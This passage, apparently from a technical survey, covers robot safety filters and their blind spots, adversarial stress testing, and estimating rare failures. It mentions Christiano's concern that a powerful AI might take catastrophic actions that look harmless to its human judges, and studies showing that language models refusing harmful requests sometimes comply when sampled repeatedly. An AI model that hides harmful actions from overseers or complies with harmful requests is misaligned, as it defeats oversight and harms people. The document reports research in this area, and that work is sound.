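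Steps within one recording depend on each other, so UNISafe gives each recording a single score, the level that 95% of its steps stay below. The block task used 100 held-out recordings, and the threshold was the 96th smallest of their scores. This guarantees at least a 95% probability that a new recording from the same source will have at least 95% of its steps below the threshold.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed hazards. A detector that gave every situation the same score would satisfy it, because it would never raise an alarm. A stricter limit on false alarms can also increase the number of missed hazards. Seo and colleagues considered requiring every step of a familiar recording to stay below the threshold, but found that this set the threshold too high and let many unfamiliar steps through. They could only use familiar data to set the threshold, because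 examples of the unfamiliar are by definition unavailable.

Bounding the rate of missed hazards requires ranking hazards instead. Mootz and colleagues score n recorded hazards for danger, choose one, and refuse any action that scores at least as high. The most cautious choice is the lowest-scoring hazard. A new hazard of the same kind has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring even lower and being allowed. Achieving a miss rate of d therefore requires at least 1/d − 1 recorded hazards, which is 99 for a rate of 1%.

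Even with enough hazards, a strict limit on misses can rule out most of the robot's safe actions. In the rolling-ball maze, the strictest limit that Mootz and colleagues tested, 0.2%, set the threshold at the lowest score among their 598 hazards. The table shows how many safe actions two of their filters refused.

| Limit on accepted hazards | Classifier on a finished world model | Separate encoder |
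|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 56% | 25% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The bound applies only to hazards "of the same kind" as those in the calibration set. The filter on the finished world model stayed within its 2% limit overall but accepted 15% of the hazards from the block. A catastrophe that has never happened is not in the calibration set, so the bound covers it only if it resembles recorded hazards closely enough to be interchangeable with them.

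### When the rules change and the picture stays the same

A threshold on ensemble disagreement doesn't help if disagreement fails to rise in a dangerous situation. UNISafe's ensemble raised no alarm on Cao and Bansal's slippery patch, where a car suddenly moved faster than it had in training.

Another adaptive filter, ACoFi, failed in the same test for a related reason. It adjusts its threshold when the safety critic's estimate exceeds the target the critic is trained to match. After the car entered the patch, this gap stayed at zero for several steps, because the critic had learned from the same mistaken world model and was consistent with it.

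Khan and Šiljak looked for the cause in a different task, in which a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained an ensemble of three networks and compared 200 pairs of runs that were identical until something changed. When the floor suddenly became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position grew by a factor of 2.79, but the networks' disagreement fell to 0.77 of its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. The largest rise in disagreement, 13%, came from a change of lighting that had no effect on the physics.

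The networks disagree when their inputs are unfamiliar. New lighting makes the inputs unfamiliar, but a slippery floor changes the outcome while leaving the inputs familiar. In principle the networks could have detected the sliding, because each prediction used three successive images. But when Khan and Šiljak removed all motion from those images, the prediction error changed by at most a few percent, even on the slippery floor. During training the friction had never varied, and the block had moved only when pushed. One image and the push were therefore nearly enough to predict the next image, so the networks could predict well without learning to use the block's motion.

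Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a larger or more varied ensemble would help, since networks that all fail to use the same evidence will make similar predictions. Training with varied friction would probably fix this case, but the next change would be in something else that training had held constant. Their ensemble was small and trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model it copied, though that model failed to use the motion in the same way. They tested only one task, and other designs may behave differently.

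This kind of alarm can miss the invented liquid that burns under a lidar. If the puddle looks like water, the input is familiar, and every network in the ensemble will predict an ordinary splash. An unprecedented hazard may look ordinary, and it sets off the alarm only if it looks unusual.

Disagreement is more informative about ordinary difficulty. Khan and Šiljak found that it ranked errors fairly well one step ahead, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined rollout. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 for actions like those in the training data and an inconclusive 0.027 for random ones. Berger and colleagues observed rollouts drifting towards familiar states in a different type of world model, and such drift can weaken the signal further.

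An ensemble can also rank its predictions correctly by uncertainty but get the scale of that uncertainty wrong. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the ensemble in a published world model of a four-legged robot. Over rollouts of 100 steps, the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the ensemble's spread were accurate. One cause was that the code fed the average prediction back to every network at each step, which kept their predictions artificially close together. Letting each network continue from its own prediction raised the figure to 33%. Lowering a filter's threshold can correct for a constant underestimate, but here the underestimate grew with the length of the rollout.

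### Learning from errors as they appear

Cao and Bansal's remedy is a safety filter that adapts to the world model's prediction errors. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new image. It derives a radius q from these errors, then scores a proposed action by the lowest safety value V of any latent state within q of the predicted one. While the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter interferes little. As the errors grow, the search covers a larger region and is more likely to find a dangerous state.

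A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. In the experiments, the aim was for the error to exceed the radius in 20% of steps. The radius is the level that a share 1 − α of past errors stay below, and after each step α changes by

0.05 × (0.2 − m),

where m is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not. An error outside the radius lowers α by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and an error inside raises α by 0.01. The two balance when one error in five falls outside. A fixed cap, calibrated on held-out recordings, keeps the search from straying into latent states that make no physical sense. The filter starts at this cap and relaxes as evidence comes in.

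This calibration also comes with a loose guarantee. With the settings of the simulated arm experiment, there is at least a 95% probability that the share of steps whose error exceeds the radius is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T in a run of T steps. For a run of 100 steps, that allows 47% of the errors to exceed the radius. The bound limits prediction errors, not accidents, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can break this assumption if the calibration runs contain no such recoveries.

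On the slippery patch, the error-based filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. In the simulated task with the globe and the vase, it had the fewest failures when conditions matched training. When Cao and Bansal gave the model delayed images or the wrong time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often treated ordinary states as unfamiliar and stalled the arm. The error-based filter completed the most runs and failed much less often than the filters without an uncertainty term.

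They then ran 480 trials on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying 120 recorded action sequences with each of four filters. Half of the sequences were successful. Under familiar conditions, every filter rescued many of the throws that would have missed. When the recordings contained a sudden, forceful jerk, UNISafe and the error-based filter still rescued many, but the other two rescued few. UNISafe could react to the jerk because it was an unfamiliar action. When the images arrived ten steps (about two thirds of a second) late, the error-based filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best filter.

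The drawback is that the filter can respond only after an error occurs. The car survived because it still had room to turn between the edge of the patch and the obstacle. If the patch had ended at a cliff, the first large error might have come too late for any action to save the car. Cao and Bansal therefore describe their method as reactive. It can help with a catastrophe if some harmless sign appears while there is still time to avoid it. A filter can compute disagreement before acting, but disagreement may not rise when the physics changes. A filter could use both signals, but it would still miss a hazard that looks familiar and strikes in a single step.

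### The cost of refusing

UNISafe replaced 38% of the actions in the block task, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. With a different policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but raised unfinished trials from 4% to 28%. A simpler version of the filter, which did not distinguish lack of knowledge from randomness, cut failures to 18% with the original policy but left 28% of trials unfinished, because it also blocked actions whose outcomes were merely noisy.

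Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure, since the robot and its surroundings remain intact. This is true when the robot can stop safely at any time, as an arm above a table can. A car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot do this, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. In such settings, someone has to know in advance which backup action is safe, and the uncertainty estimate again does not provide this knowledge about harm.

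Caution about the unfamiliar can also miss risks in familiar tasks. A robot may have slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate many times, so the models in its ensemble agree, yet the egg sometimes flips because of oil the camera does not show. UNISafe judges such a step by its expected outcome. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) introduces LUCID, a method that has the filter search for the worst plausible outcome. An imagined opponent changes the model's prediction within a calibrated distance, and the safety critic learns to withstand those changes. For a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed, LUCID cut failures from 11% to 4%, and in hardware tests the filter's failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. Other worst-case methods offer formal guarantees but require stronger assumptions.

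Seo and Bajcsy penalise the opponent for generating latent states unlike the training data, to keep it from producing absurd disasters. They calibrate this limit on familiar states, again because no others are available. The limit makes the filter less conservative, but it also makes the search less likely to generate a real disaster that resembles nothing in the recordings. Such a disaster can be plausible even though it is unfamiliar, so a method that rules out the unfamiliar as implausible loses some of the protection that UNISafe was meant to provide.

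### Letting the familiar region grow

An agent that never does anything unfamiliar also never learns anything new, so a permanent ban keeps it within its first recordings. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, let the permitted region expand. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, and repeats a cycle:

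1. It trains a world model that estimates its own uncertainty.
2. It trains a safety filter inside that model to avoid both failures and uncertain steps.
3. It trains a policy that acts in the real environment behind the filter, and adds what happens to the data.

Better data make the model certain about more states and actions, so the next filter can allow more of them. The agent therefore explores gradually outwards from what it knows and avoids regions where its predictions are guesses.

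The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. Any other step gives a reward of −1/(1 − γ) and ends the rollout. With γ = 0.9, the value is −10 if the agent leaves the permitted region at once, about 3 if it leaves after ten good steps, and 10 if it never leaves. The value therefore indicates how long the filter is expected to keep the agent inside. A small extra term rewards the filter for leaving the policy as much choice as possible, because otherwise the filter could keep the agent safe by blocking almost every action.

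In tests on two simulated tasks, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with the other methods. In one task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal far from any of the initial data. The region in which the model was certain grew until the cart could reach the goal, with at most one failure along the way. In the other task, which used a two-legged walker with a 17-dimensional state, the region grew much less and performance levelled off. Eisele and colleagues regard slow expansion in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation of the method. The comparison also excludes any failures that occurred during collection of the initial data.

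These results depend heavily on how failure was defined. In both tasks the experimenters gave the algorithm exact limits on the positions and angles that count as failures, so it only had to learn how the machine moves. Without such limits, expanding the permitted region could be dangerous near a cliff edge that the inputs do not reveal. Each safe step makes the model more certain about the next, so the region may extend past the edge.

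## Searching for failures before they happen

A robot that refuses unfamiliar actions can still have weaknesses nobody has noticed, because its designers learn only about the failures that happen to occur. They can search for others in a simulator, where the robot can crash thousands of times without harming anyone. An optimiser chooses the starting conditions, the disturbances (such as gusts of wind) or an opponent's moves, then uses the system's response to choose a harder test.

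Waiting for failures is impractical when they are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying, its maker would have to test it for at least 100 million miles. The researchers also trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, a typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester using random starting poses would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of observing a fall.

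### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The method has four steps:

1. Testers build a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings, and define failure. Here a failure was a near collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
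2. They choose the disturbances and estimate how probable each one is. Here the disturbances were the pilots' own changes of speed, direction and climb rate, with probabilities based on radar data.
3. A reinforcement learning agent plays the opponent and picks a disturbance at each step of the simulation.
4. The opponent receives a reward and uses it to choose better disturbances in the next run.

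The reward has three parts:

- log p(x | s) for each step before the end, where p(x | s) is the probability density of the disturbance x in the state s
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing

The miss distance guides the opponent before it has found any failure. For aircraft, d is the distance between them at their closest approach, so a run in which they pass 1,000 feet apart scores better than an equally probable run at 5,000 feet apart.

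The logarithms lead the opponent towards probable failures. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum measures how probable the whole sequence of disturbances is. If the bonus is large enough, the opponent first learns to cause any failure, then looks for the most probable one.

Without the logarithms, the search could return failures from which designers learn very little. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane too late for anything to prevent a crash. Suppose such a swerve has a probability of one in a million, while in another crash a pedestrian steps out (probability 0.01) just as a sensor reading arrives late (0.05). The logarithms come to −13.8 for the swerve and −7.6 for the pedestrian crash, so the opponent learns to produce the pedestrian crash, which a better system might have avoided.

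ACAS X came as a finished program with a hidden internal state, so the opponent could not save a promising situation and return to it. Instead, the opponent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so replaying them returns the simulation to the same moment.

The search started from 100 situations with two aircraft and found a near collision in 18 of them. Random sampling found none when given equal computing time. From 100 situations with three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions. Some of these exposed a flaw in how ACAS X coordinates aircraft. The system sends messages between pairs so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each can receive contradictory messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and kept closing in without gaining vertical separation.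 This is a clear case of a recombined hazard, since each message is harmless within its own pair. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

The opponent's estimate of how probable a failure is depends on the accuracy of the disturbance model. Some near collisions involved a sudden, violent manoeuvre towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the early alert that real pilots get about nearby traffic. It would be more dangerous if the model gave almost no probability to a real disturbance because nobody had recorded it, since the reward would then steer the opponent away from that disturbance. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In the other 82 two-aircraft situations, the method cannot show whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it.

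Later work made the search more efficient. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search used for the aircraft, and did so with less effort. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) reduced the number of steps they needed in a detailed simulator by first looking for failures in a fast, less accurate one.

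### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

A search for failures has little to guide it when the only feedback is whether the system failed, because every test has the same result until the first failure. Uesato and colleagues addressed this by using earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed often during training.

A neural network learned from records of the agent's training episodes to predict whether the agent would fail, given the starting condition and the stage of training. The test of the final agent drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

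They tried this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on the humanoid. With random tests, the typical driving agent took about 1,000 episodes to crash and the typical humanoid 110,000 to fall. With the predictor, these numbers dropped to 5 and 33. Across five agents, the median speed-up was 198 times for the car and 3,100 times for the humanoid. Even counting the time needed to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid. A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, typically took 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid. It found none for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those cases.

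The predictor works only if the earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with the formula

risk = g(x) · h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of the starting condition x, and h(θ) is the weakness of the agent θ. If a tight bend is ten times as risky as a gentle one for a weak driver, it is also ten times as risky for a good driver, although the good driver crashes less on both. The network can therefore learn g from the weak agents' many crashes. It does not need an accurate h, because the search only has to rank the starting conditions.

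Real agents follow this formula only roughly. Uesato and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. This could happen if the final agent has an ability that the earlier agents lacked. For example, if early versions of a driving agent were too slow to skid, their crashes would contain no information about skidding.

The method therefore still needs observed failures, but they come from other agents, which must be able to fail without serious consequences. That was possible in these experiments because every fall and crash happened in a simulator.

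### Imagining the test before running it

Uesato and colleagues' predictor goes straight from a starting condition to a risk, without working out what happens in between. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, replaced it with a world model. They trained the model on the step-by-step records of an agent's training, including the actions the agent took. Given a new test, such as a road layout, the model imagines several complete episodes. Each episode's score is

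sum over steps of (probability that the episode ends at this step) × (predicted chance that this ending is a failure),

and the test's score is the average over the imagined episodes. The tests with the highest scores then go to the real simulator, which decides whether the agent actually fails.

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with older predictors on three tasks, giving each method 50 simulator runs. The table gives the average number of new failures for the best version of each method. It also shows how well a single model ranked tests by risk, with and without imagining the episodes. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.03 for parking, 0.07 for the humanoid and 0.11 for driving.

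| Task | New failures, DreamTest | New failures, best older predictor | Ranking with imagined episodes | Ranking without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.156 | 0.121 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.393 | 0.177 |

The advantage for the humanoid could be due to chance. Imagining the episode hardly helped there, probably because the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls. Imagining the episode helped most in driving, where the outcome depends on how the agent handles a series of bends. DreamTest also had the best average ranking on five sets of tests outside its training data, such as roads with unusually sharp curves.

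The imagined episodes were often wrong in detail. In the driving task, the imagined car sometimes kept going past the point where the real one crashed. Such an error could cause an accident in a safety filter, but it matters less in a search for failures. If the model wrongly predicts a failure, one simulator run is wasted, and another test may still expose a failure the model misses.

Xu and colleagues also found two problems with earlier evaluations. First, when they reran recorded tests with the final agent, the outcome changed in 2% of parking tests, 8% of humanoid tests and 10% of driving tests. Some recorded failures no longer occurred, and the agent failed some tests it had previously passed. Second, searches that start from known failures often just find them again. In one driving experiment, about 33 of the 37 failures found per run were exact copies of recorded ones.

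Failures were fairly common in all three tasks, at between 1% and 13% of tests, so the results say little about failures as rare as one in 110,000. The same applies to Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, who tested general-purpose robot models that follow written instructions. Their method has no training records to learn from, so it begins with scenes as different from one another as possible. Once it has observed a success and a failure, it trains a predictor and gives each new scene the score

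α · (predicted chance of failure) + (1 − α) · (distance from scenes already tried),

where α grows from near 0 to 0.85 during the search. On the simple task of picking up an object, the success rate of a model called GR00T-N1.6 was 64.4% in the comparison tests and 34.7% in the tests this method chose. The method depends on failures of the very model under test, so it could not start on a robot that almost never fails.

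### Searching for errors in the world model

The methods described so far search for situations in which an agent fails. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for situations in which a world model predicts badly. In their main test, a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block, and each input to the search is a set of ordinary starting positions and a goal. For each input, they ran the simulator and the world model with the same actions and measured the gap between the simulator's outcome and the world model's prediction. They repeated this with eight random seeds and averaged the four largest gaps.

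The search method, BasinLens, combines two sources of new inputs. The first is a statistical model, fitted to the errors measured so far, that proposes inputs from anywhere in the input space if their error is likely to be large or is very uncertain. The second source changes the worst inputs found so far, one coordinate at a time, such as the pusher's starting position. Each change produces a valid input, so the search cannot return a failure that depends on an impossible scene.

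Each search could try 64 of the 12,016 valid inputs, about 0.5%. BasinLens found an error above a high threshold in 54.7% of searches, compared with 40.6% for a standard method that used only the statistical model and 10.9% for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the standard method could be due to chance at this threshold (p = 0.061), but it was clearer when averaged over 16 thresholds (p = 0.004).

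A search that keeps the largest of many noisy measurements tends to select inputs whose error was high by chance, much as a planner tends to select overrated actions. Shi and colleagues therefore remeasured selected inputs with new random seeds, in a smaller set of 576 inputs. The average error was 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the default starting position, so the weaknesses were repeatable, but the error was only moderately higher than normal.

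They also checked whether the errors were isolated. In a third set, of 3,510 inputs, they took the eight worst inputs found and moved one coordinate at a time by a single grid step. The average error in these neighbourhoods was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. The bad predictions therefore filled small regions, which a robot can avoid more easily than single points.

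In four studies with Atari games, random search or a standard method did better than BasinLens. The results also don't show how often a robot would encounter these inputs in use. For predicting catastrophes, the size of a prediction error is not enough, because it doesn't determine how much harm the error causes. A search for dangerous errors would have to look for cases in which the model predicts safety but the simulator produces harm, so it would need a cost model.

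### Editing images to find weaknesses

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited photographs to estimate how well a robot arm would grasp objects if the lighting, the table or the surroundings changed, without trying each change on the robot. This avoided the need for an accurate simulator, which can take months to build for a camera-based robot.

One method for predicting a robot policy's failures uses an image-editing model to alter images from ordinary grasping attempts, following instructions such as adding a person close to the table. A second model, which reads both images and text, checks that each edit matches its instruction. The method then measures how far each edited image is from the training images in the policy's internal representation, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The policy normally succeeded about 65% of the time,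 so the threshold was set to flag about 35% of ordinary images. If the method flags 90 of 100 edited images, it predicts a success rate of 10%.

To check the predictions, Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials on a real robot, covering two policies and twelve changes. Predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method also ranked the changes fairly well by how much they hurt performance, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. Some results were hard to guess. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres reduced one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made hardly any difference.

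This method treats unfamiliar conditions as likely to cause failure, but does so before the robot encounters them. It therefore has the same weakness as an ensemble on a slippery floor. Majumdar and colleagues note that it cannot detect a change that doesn't show in the images, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It also covers only changes that someone thought to request, and the failures studied were missed grasps, which are much less serious than a catastrophe.

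### Training on what the search finds

Once a search has found a weakness, designers can try to remove it. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the robot was predicted to do worst. After further training, its success rate in those conditions was two to seven times as high. Its success rate was also two to five times as high under other lighting and table colours for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

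Adversarial training repeats this cycle, with an opponent finding failures and the agent learning from them. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applies it to catastrophes. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

Christiano assumes that during training there is a judge, perhaps a human, who can look at any record of observations and actions and decide whether it is catastrophic. The record need not come from real events, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world at all. Before each real episode, the agent goes through a hardening process:

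1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If the judge finds a catastrophic record, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and start again.
3. If there is none, go ahead with the real episode.

This process eventually ends if the agent learns competently, but the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If the environment can respond in ten ways at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences after 20 steps. Christiano therefore replaces the complete search with an opponent that plays the part of the environment and learns to cause catastrophes. The agent may act in the real world once the opponent has failed a set number of times in a row. He hopes that if the opponent cannot cause a catastrophe, the real environment can't either.

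Christiano did not think this approach could work on its own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar worry that adversarial training may fix only one easily found kind of failure and never "bottom out" in a robust agent. After each round, the opponent has to find a new kind of failure. If it finds none, the agent may still have weaknesses that the opponent is unable to find.

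Christiano's scheme also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the essay objected that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because an environment that can do anything can produce a disaster whatever the agent does. This is the same problem as the swerving car, which Lee and colleagues handle by preferring probable disturbances. Christiano's judge should call a record catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. To do that, the judge needs to know which actions would foreseeably lead to harm, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn.

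A human may also not be competent enough to judge the agent's actions. Christiano warns that a powerful AI system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person. He suggests that the judge be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent in training.

### What a search presupposes

Every search needs a test that detects failure, a simulator or other source that can produce the hazard, and a search space that contains it.

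| Method | What recognises a failure | What produces the outcome | What the search can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A limit on the distance between aircraft | A flight simulator | Pilots' manoeuvres |
| Uesato and colleagues | A collision or a fall | A simulator | The track or the starting pose |
| Shi and colleagues | A large prediction error | A simulator beside the world model | Starting positions, goals and early actions |
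| Majumdar and colleagues | Distance from the training images | An image-editing model | Twelve changes that people chose |
| Christiano | A judge | A learned opponent | The environment's responses |

The agent no longer has to cause a real catastrophe to learn about it, but these requirements still leave a circularity, because someone must first be able to recognise the catastrophe and build a source that can produce it.

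For a hazard recorded elsewhere, engineers can often meet all three requirements, because they know what the harm looks like and what causes it. A search can then find the conditions in which a particular agent handles the hazard badly. Before the Waymo taxi drove into the flooded road, for example, a search could have varied the water depth and the speed limit and looked for cases in which the car kept going. But the simulator would have needed to model what deep water does to a car, because the search would have found no failure if the car drove through a realistic-looking flood unharmed.

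Searches are most useful for hazards that combine familiar parts in new ways. Engineers can build the parts into a simulator, and an optimiser can try far more combinations than they could list. The search that found conflicting messages between three aircraft shows that this works in practice. But a search can still miss the danger if failure is poorly defined. In the aircraft tests, each run stopped as soon as a failure occurred. A simulation of the Cruise crash that stopped at the first collision would have ended when the car hit the pedestrian, before the manoeuvre that dragged her along the road.

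For an unprecedented hazard, the simulator is usually the weak point. If every puddle in the simulator behaves like water, no search will find the fire from the invented liquid that ignites under a lidar. If engineers let the search vary the physical properties of puddles, including whether they burn, it might find the fire even though no one had thought of the liquid. But it would also find many other bizarre disasters, and if it favored probable failures, it would rank this one near the bottom.

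## Estimating the chance of a failure with no recorded cases

Searching for failures does not show how often a failure it finds would happen in use, or that the system is safe if it finds none. Statistical methods can estimate the probability of a failure that no test has produced, or put an upper bound on it. They all assume that the tests resemble future use in some respect, and the methods that can support very small probabilities with few tests assume the most.

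### What zero failures show

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

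*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same equation to self-driving cars, with each mile as a trial. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive.

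Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the distance in that calculation. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Waymo considers the mileage still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and does not report them separately. The miles also come from many versions of the software, whereas the equation holds only if the failure rate stays the same.

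Engineers usually have evidence about a car's safety besides its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, a researcher revisiting Kalra and Paddock's problem points out that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Suppose a car averages either one fatal crash per billion miles or one per 10 million, and it drives 10 million miles without one. The chance of this is 99% for the safer kind of car and 37% for the more dangerous kind. Engineers who initially put the probability that the car was the dangerous kind at 10% should lower it to 4%, while those who started at 50% should lower it only to 27%.

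The rule of three also requires past and future trials to come from the same source. The two-worlds proof showed that pressing some buttons without harm gives no upper bound on the risk of pressing an untested one.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Testers can create dangerous conditions more often than they occur in ordinary use, then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling, and its formula is

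probability of failure = average over tests of f(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Here x describes the test conditions, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. The conditions have probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the tests. Importance sampling estimates the total probability of failure, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure.

Suppose black ice occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, and a car crashes on 10% of icy trips and on no others. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary trips would probably include no crash. If testers put ice on half the trips, 1,000 trips would include about 500 icy ones and 50 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of ice divided by its frequency in the test, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, which is the true rate. In ordinary driving, it would take about 5 million trips to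 observe 50 crashes.

The weights can correct only for conditions that the tests include. Suppose the testers never thought of floods, which are as common as ice and make the car crash 20% of the time. The true crash rate is then 3 in 100,000, but the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000, and more tests would only make it look more precise. The testers also have to know p(x). If ice is ten times as common as they believe, they will underestimate the risk from ice by a factor of ten.

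Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained simulated traffic for this kind of testing. The other vehicles behave normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a learned probability. Because most moments of driving are safe, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on a related task of causing crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the 99.3% of steps that were uneventful from the training data and joined the remaining steps together.

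In ordinary simulated traffic on a two-lane motorway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres. In the trained traffic, it crashed about once in 310. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, and so did the rates for different types of crash. Reaching the same precision took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments, including ones with a real car on a test track surrounded by virtual traffic.

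One of Feng and colleagues' failed versions learned from the tests that its own traffic generated. Over time it crashed the car more and more often, yet it underestimated the crash rate. This can happen when the tests concentrate on some kinds of crash and rarely sample others. The team could detect the error because they had also run 234 million ordinary tests, which would include about 37 crashes at the rate they measured. No such check would be available for a much rarer failure.

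Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when it gets the same request again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

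Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of rare harmful answers by sampling from an altered copy of each model that was more likely to give them. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But each estimate applied only to the exact wording of a request. In one case, rewording a request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The method also requires a judge that can recognise harm and examples of unsafe answers to build the copy.

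### Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling requires examples of failure, though these can come from tests designed to provoke them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that don't require any. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

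Wu and Hilton experimented on small language models with harmless "failures", in which the model picks one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. The chosen tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce a chosen token.

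Their main method that needs no examples records the model's internal state just before the output for n inputs. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token.

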